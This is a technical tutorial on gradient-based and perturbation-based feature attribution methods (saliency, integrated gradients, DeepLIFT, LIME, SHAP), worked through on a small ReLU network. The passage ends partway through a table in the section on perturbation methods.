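# Gradient-Based and Perturbation-Based Feature Attribution: What Each Needs from the Model and Its Inputs

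## What feature attribution computes, and the two ways of computing it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu. An attribution might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive numbers and "no fatigue" a negative number, and a doctor can then judge whether the prediction is based on sensible reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) used this example to introduce the LIME method.

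They also ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words behind the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

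An attribution describes the model's behaviour on one input. A high number for "headache" means that headache raised this model's output for this patient. It does not show whether headache is good evidence of flu, which is a medical question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most methods support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare feature attribution with data attribution, which scores training examples, and component attribution, which scores neurons or layers inside the model.

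### The basic terms

Feature attribution treats a model as a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one number. Real models usually return many numbers, such as an image classifier's score for each class or a language model's probability for each possible next word, so the user picks one, say the score for "dog", as the target score. The choice between a class's raw score and its probability matters because the probability can also go up when the scores of the other classes go down. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to generate images that a classifier would rate highly for a given class.

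A feature is the unit to which an attribution method assigns a number, such as the column "income" in a table, a pixel, a patch of an image, or a word. Features need not be the quantities that the model computes with. Ribeiro and colleagues stress this difference because a text classifier may compute with long lists of decimals, while its users want explanations in terms of words.

With $d$ features, an attribution is a list of $d$ numbers. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) define an attribution method very permissively, as any mapping from an input and a model to such a list, and add that researchers have yet to agree on what a correct explanation is. Part of the difficulty is that there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many lists fit (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable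 AI*). Every method therefore needs a further condition to choose among them.

Several of the methods work only on neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by its weights, adds them up together with a constant, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice of function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

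$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0. A hidden activation is the value of a unit inside the network for a given input. A unit that computes ReLU(2a − b) has activation 5 when a is 3 and b is 1. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, such as feeding in one photograph and reading off the score for "dog".

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the target score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For $f = 3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is (3, −1). A single backward pass computes all the slopes by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the target score back to the input. In an image classifier, this gives a slope for every pixel.

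Slopes are defined only for numbers, not words, so a language model first replaces each word piece with its embedding, a list of real numbers learned in training. "Cat" might become (0.2, −1.3, 0.7, …).

A baseline is a second input with which the original is compared, such as an all-black image for a photograph. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features to keep (1) and which to remove (0). For the phrase "not very good", the mask (1, 0, 1) keeps "not" and "good" and removes "very".

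### Three questions about one prediction

"Which features mattered?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ even for a very simple model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

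The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. If the return has a slope of 1.05 for one investment and 10 for a second, an investor with one more dollar should put it into the second.

Now suppose that the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The model predicts 115,000 dollars. How much of that came from each? This is a question about contribution: one divides the score among the features, relative to a baseline, which here is investing nothing. The first investment accounts for 105,000 dollars and the second for 10,000. The ranking has flipped, and both rankings are correct. Ancona and colleagues argue that contribution is what people usually want from an explanation, while sensitivity suits tasks such as finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the output. (They call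 the two "global" and "local" attribution. That is confusing, because elsewhere in the field "local" means that an explanation concerns one prediction and "global" that it concerns a whole dataset.)

Many methods for computing contributions satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the target score at the input minus the score at the baseline. In the investment example, the attributions of 105,000 and 10,000 add up to 115,000, which is the score at the input, because the score at the baseline is zero.

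The remaining question is what happens to the score when one removes a feature. In the investment model, removing the first investment means setting it to zero, and the prediction drops by 105,000 dollars. That equals its contribution, but only because the model is linear. Sarpong and Commey use a function where the features interact:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2, \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, twice the output being explained. Dividing the change in output from the baseline (0, 0) between the features gives attributions that add up to 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, both introduced below, divide it equally, giving each feature a half.

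Attributions also depend on the baseline, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. With (1, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, since only the second differs between baseline and input. Sarpong and Commey argue that neither answer is an error, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

Attributions computed by removal can depend on how much is removed at a time. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares and recorded the effect on the score. The maps varied with the size of the squares, and only the larger squares made the main subject stand out.

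### The gradient-based family

Gradient-based methods compute attributions by sending a signal backward through the network. The best-known early example is saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues published in 2013. They took the gradient of a class score at a given image, which needs a single backward pass, and ranked the pixels by the size of their gradients. A small change to a high-ranking pixel would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010 for a different kind of classifier.

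Saliency uses no baseline, so it measures sensitivity. Two methods from 2017 added a baseline to measure contribution instead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced one of them, integrated gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still accumulates the gradient, but along a path that adds the broad structure of an image before its fine detail.

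The other 2017 method is DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. It compares each hidden activation with its value at the baseline, which they call the reference, and passes the differences back towards the input. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of output change to input change over the full difference between input and baseline. A gradient is the limit of that ratio as the change shrinks to zero, so strictly speaking DeepLIFT does not use gradients. For practical purposes it still belongs with the gradient methods, because it works backward through the network and needs access to the network's internals. Ancona and colleagues showed that, for DeepLIFT's basic rule, an ordinary backward pass gives the same result if one replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the finite ratio and multiplies the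 outcome by the difference between input and baseline.

### The perturbation-based family

Perturbation-based methods change the input, run the model again and record how the target score changes. They need only forward passes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) did this for images by covering parts of a picture and recording how the classifier's output changed. LIME (2016) removes random selections of words or image patches, runs the model on the altered inputs, and fits a small linear model to the resulting scores. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

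The Shapley value is much older and comes from economics. According to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008), Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To use it for attribution, one treats the features as the players and the target score as what the coalition earns. A feature's Shapley value is then the average change in the score when that feature joins a random group of others. The method measures these changes by removing features, and the resulting contributions add up to the difference between the score with all the features and the score with none.

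Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this approach the name SHAP. They were not the first to explain predictions with Shapley values, and they list three earlier methods that did. What they added was a common form. They showed that those three, LIME, DeepLIFT and one further method all describe a prediction with an expression of the same kind,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

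where $z$ is a mask and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$. They then proved that, once one has fixed how to fill in removed features, only the Shapley values meet three conditions that they considered desirable.

Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods overlap more than their names suggest. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, as ways of simulating feature removal, and they note that a gradient is the effect of an infinitely small perturbation. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper also includes Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward rules. For someone choosing a method, the important difference is whether it needs access to the network's internals or only to its inputs and outputs.

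### A small network as running example

A network with two inputs and one hidden unit is enough to set the methods apart. It receives only non-negative inputs and computes

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 from there on. As a network, it consists of one ReLU unit $h$ and a subtraction:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

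Shrikumar and colleagues drew this network to illustrate saturation, in which an output flattens once its inputs are large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues used a version with one input, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, for the same purpose.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $1 - x_1 - x_2$ | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the task is to divide that rise between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The two features differ in size so that an even split and a proportional split would give different numbers.

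### What a user has to settle first

On paper, one can read every value in this network and set every input. Real models are less open, so users have to know what they can read from the model before choosing a method. A company that calls someone else's model over the internet and receives only scores has query access, which is enough for LIME and for estimates of Shapley values. Saliency and integrated gradients need gradient access, which means the user can run a backward pass and read the gradients. DeepLIFT needs activation access, which means the user can read the hidden activations and change the rules for passing the signal backward.

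The type of input also matters, because integrated gradients rely on intermediate values, such as the shades between black and a pixel's actual colour. There is no word halfway between "good" and "bad", so gradient methods for language models work on the embeddings, while SHAP masks or modifies parts of the text, as *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

The hardest decision is often what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee observe that most models cannot handle arbitrary gaps in their input, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something, such as zero, an average, or a value from another example. The procedure for choosing the replacement is called the removal rule. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use a baseline for the same purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition,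 but in a photograph of a black cat, many of the cat's own pixels are black, so black does not represent the cat's absence.

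## How to run saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Saliency measures the network's response only at the input, while integrated gradients measure it at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT uses only the baseline and the input, but compares the two at every unit inside the network. On the running example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with input (2, 1), saliency gives (0, 0), while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule both give (2/3, 1/3). The baseline is (0, 0) throughout, and a later section covers how to choose one for a real model.

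### Saliency and gradient times input

A network's score is a complicated function of its input, but very close to one particular input it is almost linear:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\delta$ is a small change to the input. In a truly linear model, the size of a weight tells you how much the corresponding pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues carried this reasoning over to deep networks by treating the slopes $w_i$ as if they were the weights of a linear model. The saliency of feature $i$ is $|w_i|$, and the procedure is short:

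1. Run the network forward on the input and pick the target score.
2. Run one backward pass from the target score to the input. This gives a slope for every number in the input.
3. Take the absolute value of each slope.
4. If a feature consists of several numbers, combine them. For a colour pixel, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the red, green and blue values.

They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. To find objects with these maps, they took the most salient 5% of pixels as a seed and let a colour-based segmentation algorithm grow the region, since the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In the localisation contest of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method had an error of 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had never trained their network on object positions.

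Step 3 discards the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score ranks as high as one that raises it. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their comparison for this reason. Anyone who needs the signs can skip this step.

A close relative keeps the sign and multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient times input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, found that the multiplication improved saliency maps considerably. Unlike the gradient alone, the product estimates how far the score would fall if the feature went to zero, so its baseline is zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. With another baseline, one multiplies the gradient by $x_i - x'_i$ instead. Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the added sharpness in image maps may come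 from the input image itself.

Saliency and gradient times input both fail on the running example. At the input (2, 1), the hidden unit receives $1 - 2 - 1 = -2$. A ReLU is flat for negative values, so the gradient through the unit is zero and both methods return (0, 0).

### Saturation

The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, but all of that rise happens before the sum of the inputs reaches 1. At (2, 1) the sum is already 3, so the gradient there is zero. This is called saturation, and it means that a zero gradient is not evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if it is the only one that differs between the input and the baseline and the scores differ, a requirement that gradients do not meet.

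This problem also occurs when the function is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with baseline 0 and input 1. The score rises by 0.993, but the slope at the input is only 0.034, so gradient times input accounts for about 3% of the change. The problem occurs routinely in networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which level off at both ends.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that methods which remove one feature at a time underestimate saturated features, as gradients do. In the running example, setting only $x_1$ to zero changes the input to (0, 1), but the output is still 1. Setting only $x_2$ to zero does not change the output either.

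You can test for saturation by multiplying each slope by the difference between input and baseline, adding up the products, and comparing the total with the actual change in the score. Here the total is 0 and the change is 1. A large mismatch shows that the slopes at the input cannot account for the prediction, though other kinds of curvature may also cause a mismatch.

How often saturation causes problems in practice depends on the network. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, by erasing the pixels that each method identified as distinguishing one digit from another. They found that gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients and concluded that saturation is not common on that task.

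### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope over the whole line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ marks the position on the line from the baseline ($\alpha = 0$) to the input ($\alpha = 1$). The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along this line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input.

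In the running example, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so the sum of the inputs is $3\alpha$. The output rises until $3\alpha = 1$, so both slopes are 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, and both average 1/3. Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 1, gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3). The network is symmetric in its two inputs, and $x_1$ has twice the attribution because it moved twice as far.

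A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and note both target scores.
2. Build the $m$ intermediate inputs. For a photograph and a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the photograph. (Whether such blends make sense for a given kind of input is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)
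3. Run a forward and a backward pass on each of them and average the slopes feature by feature.
4. Multiply each average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with the difference between the two scores from step 1. If they disagree, increase $m$.

With a single step and a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients formula reduces to gradient times input. Gradient times input misses saturated features because it uses the slope at the input instead of the average slope along the line from the baseline to the input.

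### Why the attributions add up

Step 5 works because integrated gradients satisfy completeness. The proof takes a few lines. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score at position $\alpha$ on the line. As $\alpha$ increases, feature $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

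Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. The right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The proof requires a function without jumps. ReLU networks are continuous, and the kinks where their slope is undefined do not affect the integral. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps and its slope is zero everywhere else, so integrated gradients would assign zero to every feature.

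Completeness is useful when the size of each attribution matters, not just the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums from a person's credit record, where one may want to know how many dollars each item added to the premium.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the total between features. If the path from the baseline to the input raises $x_1$ to 2 first and then $x_2$ to 1, the output reaches 1 while $x_1$ is still rising, and the attribution is (1, 0). In the opposite order it is (0, 1). Both are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they should get equal attributions. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. Averaging over several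 paths can also guarantee it, as the Shapley value does.

A curved path can still be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues' coarse-to-fine path satisfies completeness because the proof above applies to any smooth path between the two endpoints.

### How many steps are enough

The sum only approximates the integral, and the running example shows how the error behaves.

| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Shortfall from 1 |
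|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Exact | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

With ten steps, the points at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 lie on the climbing part of the line and the other seven on the flat part, so the average slope is 3/10 instead of 1/3. Twenty steps give the same average, since six of the twenty points lie on the climb. The estimate can also be too high. With five steps and the slope measured in the middle of each, two of the five points lie on the climb and the total is 1.2.

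So the user can check whether there are enough steps by comparing the total with the actual change in the score. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) states as a theorem that the gap between them, the completeness gap, equals the error of the numerical integral. But a small gap does not guarantee that each feature's attribution is accurate, because errors in individual features can cancel in the total. For example, let $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The exact attribution is (1, −1). A single step gives (2, −2), which doubles both values but still gives the correct total of 0.

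Doubling the number of steps reveals the problem, because the attribution changes to (1.5, −1.5). *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of Earth-system models, checks the completeness gap and compares attributions from $m$ and $2m$ steps. However, it compares them by correlation, which ignores overall scale and would miss this error. Comparing the attribution values directly is safer.

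In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues advised that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. For a translation system they used 100 to 1,000, because the network was highly nonlinear. Later experience stretches the range in both directions:

- *GNN-VIEW* suggests 8 steps for use on a local graphics processor, after finding that the gap still varied a lot with 4.
- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses numerical integration to divide an image classifier's output among 16,384 paths through the network. The completeness error was already below 1% of the output change at 8 steps. At 64 steps, the list of top paths overlapped by more than 0.9 with the list from 512 steps on the vast majority of images.
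- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps on language models. About 500 were enough for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. Qwen converged more slowly and less evenly, so it got 1,000.
- *XU-RS* (2026), also on language models, compared a prompt with 128 baselines. It used 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the remaining five.

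In the last case, the number of steps varied between baselines even with the same model, so a step count from another paper is at most a starting point. The completeness check takes only two forward passes and an addition, so there is little reason to skip it. The gap should be judged relative to the change in the score, unless that change is close to zero. The ratio is then meaningless, and only the comparison with doubled steps helps.

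### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT computes a complete attribution without an integral by propagating differences in activation backward through the network. Here $\Delta$ denotes the value at the input minus the value at the baseline.

1. Run the network forward on the input and record the activation of every unit.
2. Do the same for the baseline.
3. Subtract, to get $\Delta$ for every unit.
4. Compute a multiplier for each connection between a unit and the next, using the rules below.
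5. Starting from the target score, pass the multipliers back to the input.
6. Multiply each feature's multiplier by its $\Delta x_i$. The results should add up to the change in the target score.

A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference. If $C$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that one assigns to $\Delta x$, then

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

To get from an input $x_i$ to a target $t$ through a layer of hidden units $h_j$, one multiplies along each route and adds up the routes:

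$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_j}\; m_{\Delta h_j \Delta t}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. It has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so one backward pass is enough.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. Each input contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is the weight $w_i$. The constant $b$ cancels because it is the same for the input and the baseline.

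The Rescale rule applies to functions with a single input, such as a ReLU. That input must account for the entire change in the output, so the multiplier is $\Delta h / \Delta z$. When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, this ratio becomes numerically unstable, so one uses the derivative instead.

The running example needs only these two rules:

| Unit | At baseline | At input | $\Delta$ | Multiplier to the next unit |
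|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | −2 | −3 | 1/3 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | |

The ReLU's slope at the input is 0, but its multiplier is $(-1)/(-3) = 1/3$, so the product along the route is $(-1) \times \tfrac13 \times (-1) = \tfrac13$ for both features. Multiplying by 2 and 1 gives attributions of (2/3, 1/3), the same as integrated gradients.

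### When inputs cancel: the RevealCancel rule

Rescale can give misleading contributions when some inputs push a unit up and others push it down. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Take the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). The ReLU receives 2 and returns 2, so its multiplier is 1. Feature $x_1$ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Feature $x_2$ contributes 1. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$, although setting either input to 0 would make the output 0.

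The RevealCancel rule splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part $\Delta z^+$ and a negative part $\Delta z^-$. It then measures what the positive part does on its own and what it does after the negative part, and takes the average:

$$\Delta h^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the unit's nonlinear function and $z^0$ is its input at the baseline. The formula for $\Delta h^-$ is the same with plus and minus swapped. $\Delta h^+$ and $\Delta h^-$ are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. In the example, $\Delta z^+ = 3$ and $\Delta z^- = -1$. The positive part adds 3 on its own and 2 after the negative part, so $\Delta h^+ = 2.5$. The negative part adds 0 on its own and −1 after the positive part, so $\Delta h^- = -0.5$. Feature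 $x_1$ gets $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, and $x_2$ also gets 0.5.

In the running example both inputs push the hidden unit in the same direction. Nothing cancels, and RevealCancel gives (2/3, 1/3) again.

For the minimum, integrated gradients assign (0, 1), as Rescale does, because $x_2$ is the smaller input along the whole line. Shrikumar and colleagues call results like this misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and see no error. They note that their method credits the critical variable while the Shapley value would split the credit evenly, and they call the preference "somewhat subjective". The better choice depends on whether the reader wants to know which input limited the output, which favors (0, 1), or which inputs the output needs at all, which favors an even split.

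Rescale is sometimes a better choice than RevealCancel. If a unit fires only above a threshold and anything below the threshold is noise, Rescale correctly passes back nothing for that noise, while RevealCancel may give credit to positive and negative noise separately. In experiments on simulated DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got the cleanest results by using Rescale on the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer that combines them. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), DeepLIFT's own software made this mixture its default. Captum's *deep lift* supports only Rescale.

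The choice of target score also affects the attributions from a complete method. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of zero, where the sigmoid is 0.5. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output rises to almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ receives 0.5. If $x_2$ is also 100, the output is still 1, but the two features share the 0.5, so $x_1$ receives only 0.25 although its value is unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum that goes into the sigmoid, where $x_1$ receives 100 in both cases. For a classifier with many classes, they also subtract a feature's average contribution across all classes, because raising every class score equally doesn't change the probabilities.

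### Same outputs, different attributions

Consider a second way of building the running example:

$$y = \min\big(1,\; \min(1, x_1) + \min(1, x_2)\big)$$

This network caps each input at 1 before adding the two. For non-negative inputs, it always gives the same output as the previous network. If either input reaches 1, both networks return 1, and if neither does, the caps on the inputs have no effect.

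Integrated gradients still give (2/3, 1/3), because slopes depend only on the function and the function has not changed. With Rescale, the result is different. Each cap is built from a ReLU as before, and its multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input:

- The cap on $x_1$ receives a change of 2 and passes on a change of 1, so its multiplier is 1/2.
- The cap on $x_2$ receives 1 and passes on 1, so its multiplier is 1.
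- The outer cap receives a change of 2 and passes on 1, so its multiplier is 1/2.

Feature $x_1$ gets $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and $x_2$ gets $1 \times 1 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. Changing only the wiring has changed the attribution from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2).

Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions, a property they named implementation invariance. They argue that a large network can often represent the same function with different sets of weights, and that an explanation of the prediction should not depend on which set training happens to reach.

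They trace DeepLIFT's failure to the chain rule. Ordinary slopes obey it, so a backward pass gives the same answer whatever intermediate quantities it goes through. Ratios of finite differences, they argue, do not obey it in general. The formula they print to show this involves a single chain of quantities, and there the ratios do multiply correctly, because the middle term cancels:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h}\cdot\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}$$

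The argument requires units with several inputs, such as the outer cap. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), $\min(1, x_1)$ rises twice as fast as $\min(1, x_2)$. When their sum reaches 1 and the output stops rising, they equal 2/3 and 1/3, which are the integrated gradients. Rescale uses only the total change in each inner cap, which is from 0 to 1 for both, so it gives them equal credit. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that, in general, Rescale amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time. Each layer has its own straight line, so the lines depend on how the network is divided into layers.

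One might object that the two versions of the running example disagree for negative inputs. At (3, −1), for instance, the original returns 1 and the rewritten version returns 0. Sundararajan and colleagues have a pair that agrees everywhere:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

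At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the left network and (2, −1) for the right one. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

Sources disagree on whether DeepLIFT is implementation invariant. The 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey lists DeepLIFT with Rescale as implementation invariant in its table of gradient methods, but these examples contradict that entry. Elsewhere the survey says the property depends on the rule and the architecture, which is closer to the truth. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, which applies DeepLIFT to hidden units, states that the method is not implementation invariant and gives this as a reason it may not always be preferable.

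### How close DeepLIFT comes to integrated gradients

DeepLIFT with Rescale and integrated gradients give similar attributions on many networks. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the two on digit, photograph and text classifiers, and recommend DeepLIFT with Rescale as a faster approximation of integrated gradients.

The exception is networks that multiply activations together, such as the LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates scale other signals up or down. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1). Integrated gradients attributes 3/4 of this rise to $x_1$ and 1/4 to $x_2$. DeepLIFT, run as an ordinary backward pass with Rescale ratios at the ReLUs, attributes 1 to each input. These attributions add up to 2 instead of 1, a failure of completeness that step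 6 of the procedure would catch.

The failure comes from the missing rule for products, not from finite differences as such. *Not Just A Black Box* contains a rule that splits the joint effect of two factors equally between them. With that rule, the attribution is (1/2, 1/2) and completeness holds again. Users who rely on automatic differentiation should check whether their software handles products this way.

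### The case for finite differences

The DeepLIFT paper gives several arguments for the method. One is that it handles saturation. A ReLU that has switched off has zero slope but still carries information, which DeepLIFT recovers by comparing the ReLU's value with its baseline value.

Gradient times input can also jump at a threshold. For a single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with baseline 0, the output is 0 at $x = 10$ and 0.1 at $x = 10.1$. Between these two points, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.1, and the offsetting −10 belongs to the constant rather than to any feature. DeepLIFT assigns 0.1. Shrikumar and colleagues saw the same jump in their DNA simulation. As the match between a stretch of DNA and a known pattern improved, the gradient times input scores rose sharply at a certain match strength, then barely differed between good and excellent matches.

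Both arguments are objections to plain gradients, and Shrikumar and colleagues grant that integrated gradients also solve both problems. They object to integrated gradients because computing a good integral takes more computation than DeepLIFT's single backward pass, and because the method gives all the credit to one input of a minimum function.

The DNA simulation tested the second of these with a network trained to recognise artificial sequences that contained two patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, together. Since the network needs both patterns, a good method should give both a positive score. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale all sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, but DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. On the digit images, RevealCancel was also the best of the backward methods at choosing pixels to erase, and replacing it with Rescale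 made the results worse.

Rescale uses finite differences and still missed TAL1, so the successful detection came from treating positive and negative contributions separately. Rescale's main advantage over integrated gradients is therefore speed.

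## How to run LIME and Shapley methods

Perturbation methods use nothing but the model's scores. For the running example, $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), there are only four scores to work with, one for each way of keeping or removing the two features:

| Mask | Masked input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
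| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |

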